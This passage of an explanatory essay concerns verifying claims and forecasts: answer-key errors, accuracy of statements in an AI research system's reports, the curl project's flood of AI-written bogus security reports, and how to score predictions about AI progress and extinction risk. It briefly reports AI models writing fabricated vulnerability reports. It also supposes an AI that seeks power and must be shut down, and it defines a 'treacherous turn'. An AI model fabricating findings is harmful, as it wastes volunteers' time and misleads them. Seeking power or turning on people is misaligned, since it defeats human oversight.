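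Errors in an answer key limit the score of even a perfect system. If five of 50 answers in the key were wrong, a system that made no mistakes would score 90%, and training a model on that key would penalize it for correct answers. These false rejections by the verifier matter more as models improve, because errors in the key will cause a larger share of the remaining disagreements.

Rechecking only the disagreements can also introduce a bias, because when a model and a specialist make the same mistake, their answers agree and nobody looks again. Two people working independently would rarely reach the same wrong number in a long calculation, but a shared error is possible if both relied on the same faulty paper, and some of the specialists had used AI tools on their solutions. The correction from "wrong" to "right" is still convincing, because the specialists had no obvious reason to favor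 the machine over themselves.

The specialists did most of the work of this checking. They had to supply a problem relevant to current research, keep its solution private, and later re-examine their own work. Chandra and colleagues also stress that calculation comes late in physics. A researcher must first choose a worthwhile question and make it calculable, and no answer key exists for that choice.

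### Conclusions drawn from data

Many research reports mix statements that are easy to check with others that require judgment. In *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues describe an AI system that works for up to twelve hours, analyzing a dataset, reading related papers and writing a report. Every statement in the report cites either the code or the literature behind it. Scientists checked 102 statements from three reports and judged 79.4% accurate.

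The average conceals a large difference between types of statement. The number of statements in each group follows from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Number checked | Judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim about the literature | 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines findings | 19 | 57.9% |

A scientist can check a data analysis by rerunning it and a claim about the literature by reading the cited paper, but no similar procedure will settle whether findings support a proposed biological mechanism. The system had better feedback for the first two kinds of statement, which fits the thesis. However, interpretation is also harder for people, so the difference could come from the difficulty of the task. The gap between data analysis and interpretation is a little over two standard errors, and all the statements came from only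 three reports.

The statements readers most want are often the least reliable. Suppose a conclusion depends on one analysis, one claim from the literature and one interpretation, and that their errors are independent. It would hold up only about 41% of the time, although four-fifths of the individual statements in the Kosmos report are accurate. The report's citations let a scientist check the analysis and the literature claim quickly and spend most of her time on the interpretation. Kosmos is now a year old, and newer systems may do better.

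### The curl project's security reports

Checking is hardest to sustain when anyone can send in a claim and volunteers have to answer it. The curl project maintains a free program that transfers data over the internet and is built into a vast number of devices. From 2019 it paid people who reported security flaws. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, says the scheme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost just over $100,000.

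The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. AI models wrote many of the bad reports, and these were long, polite and full of technical detail. One from May 2025 described an attack using a function that did not exist.

The reward scheme had the same flaw as a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers. A false report wasted only a few minutes of the sender's time, while a true one could earn hundreds or thousands of dollars, so it made sense to submit anything a chatbot produced. One possible remedy was a refundable deposit. By the penalty formula, a $111 deposit for a $1,000 reward would discourage anyone who thought a report had less than a 10% chance of being right, but it would also discourage honest researchers who could not spare the money. Stenberg instead stopped offering rewards at the end of January 2026.

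According to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), three or four members of the project's security team reviewed each report, each spending half an hour or sometimes several hours on it. Even if only three people spend half an hour each, a confirmation rate of 5% means about 30 hours of work for each real vulnerability, and a rate of 15% means about 10 hours.

A bug report is easier to check when it includes a demonstration that anyone can run. If the report comes with a short program that makes curl crash, a developer can try it in minutes instead of searching the code for a flaw that may not exist. A description of a crash is no substitute, because a chatbot can invent one. The developer still has to decide whether a real crash would help an attacker, since many faults are ordinary bugs.

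AI tools can also produce leads worth checking. In autumn 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of suspected faults he had found with AI-based code analyzers. The developers fixed about 50 of them, though most were not vulnerabilities. Better feedback and accountability may both explain why his list was more useful than the anonymous reports, since his tools pointed to specific places in the real code and he had a reputation to protect.

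By April 2026, Stenberg said the new difficulty was the number of good reports. The project was receiving fewer worthless reports but many more in total. Easier checking can't fully explain the improvement in quality, because models had also improved and the rewards had ended. The volunteers were still spending hours a day on security reports, and now they also had to fix the flaws described in them.

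## What can be trusted about a prediction nobody can check in time?

A curl developer can test a security report in minutes if it comes with a program to run. Nobody can do the same for the claim that AI will soon transform medicine, because it has no date and "transform" could mean many things. To test it, someone has to replace it with a question such as "Will life expectancy at birth in the United States reach 82 years in 2030, according to the National Center for Health Statistics?"

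This question has a date, a threshold and a source, so two people who disagree about AI can each give a probability and later see who came closer. But the claim has changed. Life expectancy could reach 82 because fewer people die of drug overdoses. AI could also greatly improve cancer diagnosis without moving the national average by 2030, so someone could be right about AI in medicine and still get the question wrong.

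Asking several overlapping questions can track a broad claim more closely than asking one, but people have to write and forecast more questions. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool*, describes a method from the research center CSET that combines such questions into one index. An index for medicine might combine the number of approved drugs that AI designed with the time doctors take to reach a diagnosis. Some ideas are still hard to define. Sempere gives "disempowering humanity" as an example, and mentions a colleague who knows of at least five definitions of human-level AI.

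The exact wording of a question can decide its answer. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven very hard problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, and offered $1 million for the first correct solution to each (Fortune, 2026). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), the median expert on a panel of 339 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of them, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has a stricter test, which requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The median forecast was August 2035.

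In September 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model resolved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, according to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026). On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper, and independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof checkers.

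The answer to the panel's question is therefore yes, about 14 years before its deadline. But the Riemann proof doesn't meet the terms of the Metaculus question, because a mathematician worked with the AI and did not publish the proof in a journal. Someone who wanted to know how good AI would become at mathematics would have learned more from the panel's looser question, but the stricter Metaculus question leaves less room to argue about how much the AI contributed.

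### Track records that nobody scored

Commentators on AI can make predictions for years without anyone scoring them. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), the programmer Luu examined the predictions of Ed Zitron, a widely cited critic who has argued that AI models cannot improve much further and that the companies behind them are in trouble. Luu had ChatGPT list Zitron's predictions without favoring right or wrong ones, then read the posts they came from. Luu discarded predictions that no outcome could contradict and those that were almost certain to come true.

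A Reddit user said Zitron had wrongly predicted that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu found that Zitron had actually predicted that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. OpenAI already expected its costs to exceed its revenue, so it had few other options.

Easy predictions can hide a terrible record on bold ones. Suppose a commentator makes ten bold predictions with 99% confidence and all ten fail. The Brier score for those ten is 0.98, close to the worst possible. If the commentator also makes 990 safe predictions with 99% confidence and they all come true, the overall score improves to 0.01, which looks excellent.

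Luu concluded that Zitron's remaining predictions were generally wrong, including some very confident ones. Zitron called Google's goal of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot "a number so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired," but Gemini reached 750 million. In 2024, he described Meta as "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% in both 2024 and 2025.

The Gemini case is convincing because Google had named a number in advance. Other parts of the audit depend more on Luu's judgment. Luu read some of Zitron's phrases as expressing at least 99.9999% confidence, although Zitron never gave such a figure and may have been exaggerating. Luu also expected the audit to contain errors, and corrected one after a reader pointed out that Zitron had probably been writing about GPT-4.5, not GPT-5.

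Optimists have benefited from loose scoring too. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy, but Luu checked the same predictions and found only 7% were right. The gap suggests that much of the score depended on who interpreted the predictions.

In a similar dispute on LessWrong, Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, criticized Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky had mocked Metaculus forecasters, whose expected date for an early form of general AI kept moving closer, but he had not posted forecasts of his own for comparison. Jotto999 argued that a track record requires predictions recorded in advance, with numerical probabilities and unambiguous outcomes, and enough of them to rule out a fluke.

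Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Jotto999's post that he had made at least one successful prediction. In April 2022, he had publicly wondered what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three more years, which implied that it would move again. A month later, the forecast moved by a similar amount. Another user, Eli Tyre, objected that if the forecast had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. A third commenter argued that most Metaculus forecasters would also have expected the forecast to move by five years at some point in three years. The forecast date for general AI later moved from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 that September, and then back to March 2038.

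The commenters also disagreed about who had won an earlier debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had predicted that AI would learn to use a hand-built database of facts well before it could use ordinary human writing, and language models proved him wrong. But Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, thought Yudkowsky's idea that a small group could quickly take over the world with AI also looked worse in hindsight, since AI projects now cost billions of dollars. Yudkowsky and Hanson had not agreed beforehand how much each point would count, so each can still claim to have won.

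Christiano and Yudkowsky managed to agree on one bet. Yudkowsky gave a 16% chance, and Christiano 8%, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability, so someone who had trusted the two equally on AI progress should now favor him by two to one. That is fairly weak evidence, and Christiano had warned that the result would be mostly noise. He also said that people are more likely to taunt someone over a lost bet than to boast about a win, which gives commentators a good reason not to bet.

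### Can a warning be untestable and still be true?

If Yudkowsky's most important prediction came true, everyone would be dead and nobody could score it. Sempere writes that some views about AI are "unfalsifiable until a hypothesized treacherous turn in which humanity dies". A treacherous turn is the moment when an apparently cooperative AI turns against people. People who hold these views often don't have strong enough opinions about the near future to bet on it.

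Critics object mainly to high confidence without intermediate predictions. They argue that a theory good enough to justify 90% confidence in a disaster should also imply something unusual about the years before it. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also predict where telescopes will see it next month.

Defenders answer that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the path to it. Nobody can say when a particular atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is about one in a billion billion. Similarly, a beginner will almost certainly lose to a chess champion, even though nobody can predict the moves.

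These examples show that a prediction can be reliable without any intermediate predictions. But physicists know half-lives from watching vast numbers of atoms decay, and champions have already beaten many beginners. Nobody has a comparable record of what happens after people build an AI much more capable than themselves, so the examples give little reason to be highly confident about this ending.

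Yudkowsky has also defended his reluctance to name dates. In a passage that Jotto999 quotes, he says he avoids giving probabilities "for fear that my verbalized probabilities will be stupider than my intuitions". Jotto999 answers that practice would improve the probabilities, and that Yudkowsky can't know how good his intuitions are without testing them. Daniel Kokotajlo thought he and Yudkowsky both understood general AI better than typical Metaculus forecasters, but he conceded in the comments that outsiders could reasonably trust Metaculus instead. He pointed out, however, that the questions about general AI "have mostly not resolved yet and will not resolve for some years".

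The opposite prediction, that all will be well, is no easier to confirm early. An optimist expects next year to pass without a catastrophe, but so does a pessimist who thinks the danger begins only when AI is much more powerful. If both gave that outcome a 99% chance, its happening does not favor either view.

Suppose instead that the pessimist gives a 60% chance, and the optimist 20%, that by 2030 a developer will have to shut down an AI that is seeking power. If that happens, the odds shift toward the pessimist by a factor of three. If it doesn't, they shift toward the optimist by a factor of two, because the optimist gave that outcome 80% and the pessimist 40%.

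Critics are therefore right to ask for intermediate predictions, but they should ask the optimists for them too. A warning without such predictions may still be true, but a stranger can judge it only by its arguments. Very high confidence on either side needs much stronger arguments than a modest estimate of the risk does.

### Does skill on checkable questions carry over?

One alternative is to trust people who have been accurate about other things. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked superforecasters and specialists about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The organizers' invitation, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, lists questions about the next three years, the next ten, and thirty or more years ahead. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*,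 169 people took part over four months and had incentives to forecast accurately and to give explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about the long-term danger from AI. Four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

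The groups did about equally well on the early questions, so outsiders could not use accuracy to decide which group to side with. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily explain. Superforecasters and specialists both did far better than educated members of the public, but as individuals they failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend.

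People who were more accurate on the early questions did not consistently give higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks. This is weak evidence that accuracy and risk estimates are unrelated, because there were few questions and the participants were similar, so chance could have hidden a modest link. Even a strong link would only have shown what accurate short-term forecasters believe about 2100, and they could all be wrong.

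Scoring forecasters on short-term questions may even reward bad habits. Sempere considers a world with a 2% chance of a terrible pandemic each year. A forecaster who says 2% every year is exactly right, but one who says 0% gets a better score in every year without a pandemic. There is a 67% chance that twenty years will pass without one, so the worse forecaster will probably be ahead by then.

Jotto999 argues that someone who is well calibrated on three-year questions about AI may still be useless on thirty-year ones, but that someone who is badly calibrated on the three-year questions is an even worse bet. A poor short-term record is therefore a good reason to discount a distant forecast, though a strong record is only a modest reason to believe one.

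### What the surprises about AI show

Both groups in the tournament underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave in 2022 to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
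| Gold level at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the specialists' would imply one in 500. That gap would be very strong evidence that the specialists understood AI better. But language models that improve faster than expected will probably do better on all four tests, so the results are closer to a single surprise than to four separate ones. In the extreme case where they always occur together, the chance of all four can be no higher than the lowest figure in each column. The evidence would then favor the specialists by less than four to one.

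The specialists did worse on climate technology, where both groups overestimated progress but the specialists did so by more. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.6 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may expect more progress in their own fields, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

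Forecasters were surprised again in 2026. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters that summer gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came in September, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

If an AI breakthrough happens after a forecaster gave it a 5% chance, that alone does not show that the forecaster was badly calibrated, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. A better test would collect every 5% forecast about AI, including those for breakthroughs that didn't happen, which people are less likely to remember. Alexander says that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, though some of the experts he consulted doubt that forecasting AI poses any special problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is a partial counterexample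 to his claim, because the median forecast in that survey was mostly accurate for tests related to AI research.

Superforecasters sometimes predict faster AI progress than specialists do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert expected this by 2030, and the public by 2037.

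The surprises are a good reason to raise these forecasters' estimates of near-term AI progress, particularly in mathematics. They are a much weaker reason to change the forecasters' estimates of extinction risk, which also depend on whether people can control powerful AI and how governments respond. A forecaster who expected AI to win an Olympiad medal later than it did could still be right about the danger, or even too pessimistic.

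### Questions that begin with "if"

Policymakers often need to know what would happen if they acted differently. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as the chance of a stock market crash if the opposition wins the next election. If the opposition loses, nobody can score the forecast.

AI forecasters' good results on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones. Alexander reports that, about a year before his November 2026 post, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse. The systems seemed not to fully understand the questions. Experts he spoke to thought that newer systems were probably still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, but they would not guess how the systems compared with an average smart person. The institute expected results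 from a better test within a few months.

Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show what causes what. Suppose the economy has a 50% chance of being bad on election day. The opposition wins 80% of the time in a bad economy and 20% of the time in a good one. Whoever wins, a bad economy has a 70% chance of still being bad the following year, and a good one has a 20% chance of turning bad.

In this example, the chance of a bad economy the following year is 60% if the opposition wins and 30% if it loses. Both forecasts are correct, yet the election result has no effect on the economy. Voters who mistook the conditional forecast for a causal one would conclude that electing the opposition doubles the risk.

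A forecaster can remove this distortion by comparing cases that start with the same economy. The outcome of a real election has many other possible causes, and ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations. A person couldn't forecast that many one by one, but an AI system could with more computing. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

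The institute is studying causal forecasts with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Unlike historians studying an election, researchers can replay a saved game many times with one thing changed and compare the results with those of the unchanged game. If a change raised a player's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, they would need about 385 replays of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

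The game Freeciv provides verifiable feedback on causal questions, whose answers can almost never be checked in the real world. But an AI system that predicts the effect of building a library in the game may be poor at predicting the effect of a real tax. Alexander hopes, more modestly, that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions will be similar in the game and in the real world.

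If a forecast of AI disaster persuades governments to take precautions and no disaster follows, the forecast will look wrong even if the precautions prevented it. Sempere points out that asking forecasters to estimate the risk without precautions doesn't help, because nobody can score that estimate once governments have acted.

### Substitutes for an outcome

When an outcome will come too late to check a forecast in time, forecasters can look for earlier events that would change their forecast. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk, and turned their suggestions into 75 questions. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will seriously harm civic life, for example by preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Eight superforecasters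 then estimated how likely each event was and how the answer to each question would change their estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100.

A useful indicator must be reasonably likely to occur and must change the forecast substantially if it does. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 2% chance, and an event with a 10% chance of occurring would raise her estimate to 11% if it happened and lower it to 1% if it didn't. Her estimate will change by an average of 1.8 percentage points. An event that would raise her estimate to 50% but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring would change it by an average of about 0.1 points.

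McCaslin and colleagues compared some of their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions with answers due by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative. But this measure reflects how much the forecasters expected to change their minds, and they could be wrong about which events are warning signs. The experts cared more about whether developers had made AI systems reliably follow human intentions, while the superforecasters cared more about concrete harms, so an event that alarmed one group might not concern the other. Even the best question scored only 6.34% of the maximum. The interviews and question writing also took a lot of work.

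Consistency checks can find mistakes without waiting for any event. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will match human experts in every field by 2040. She gives a catastrophe by 2050 a 20% chance if that happens and a 2% chance if it doesn't. Her overall chance of a catastrophe should then be:

0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 2% = 9.2%

If she separately puts the chance of a catastrophe at 25%, at least one of her four numbers must be wrong, but the check doesn't show which. She could make her forecasts consistent by lowering the 25% to 9.2% or by raising the 20% to about 60%. Someone with absurd beliefs can pass every check, so consistency is a minimum standard and only weak evidence of accuracy.

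Organizers can also score forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers. They might ask forecasters what a group of experts will say next year about the risk in 2100, and score the forecasts within a year. But this method rewards knowledge of the group's opinion, even when the group is wrong. A forecaster who believes the risk is 40% and expects the group to say 5% will do best by answering 5%.

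Readers can easily confuse the two kinds of answer. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise a report on its expert panel because of an error about a question that asked for other people's predictions.

Forecasters can argue from known mechanisms without relying on other forecasters' opinions. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead because they have tested the laws of motion on many earlier events. Bio Anchors, a well-known attempt to do this for AI, used the human brain as a guide to estimate when developers would have enough computing power to build human-level AI. It put the median date in 2053, and a later calculation moved that to 2043.

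*What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, describes even 2043 as somewhat late. It cites a 2025 review that found the forecasts had underestimated how fast the effective computing power behind AI would grow. A mechanism can be partly right and still give a badly wrong date, because a small error in a growth rate compounds over decades. If computing power grows fourfold a year instead of threefold, it will be about 18 times the expected amount after ten years.

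Bio Anchors stated its assumptions as numbers, so reviewers could compare them with data from 2020 to 2025 and correct the forecast decades before the date it predicted. They could not have done this with only a statement that human-level AI would come in the 2050s.
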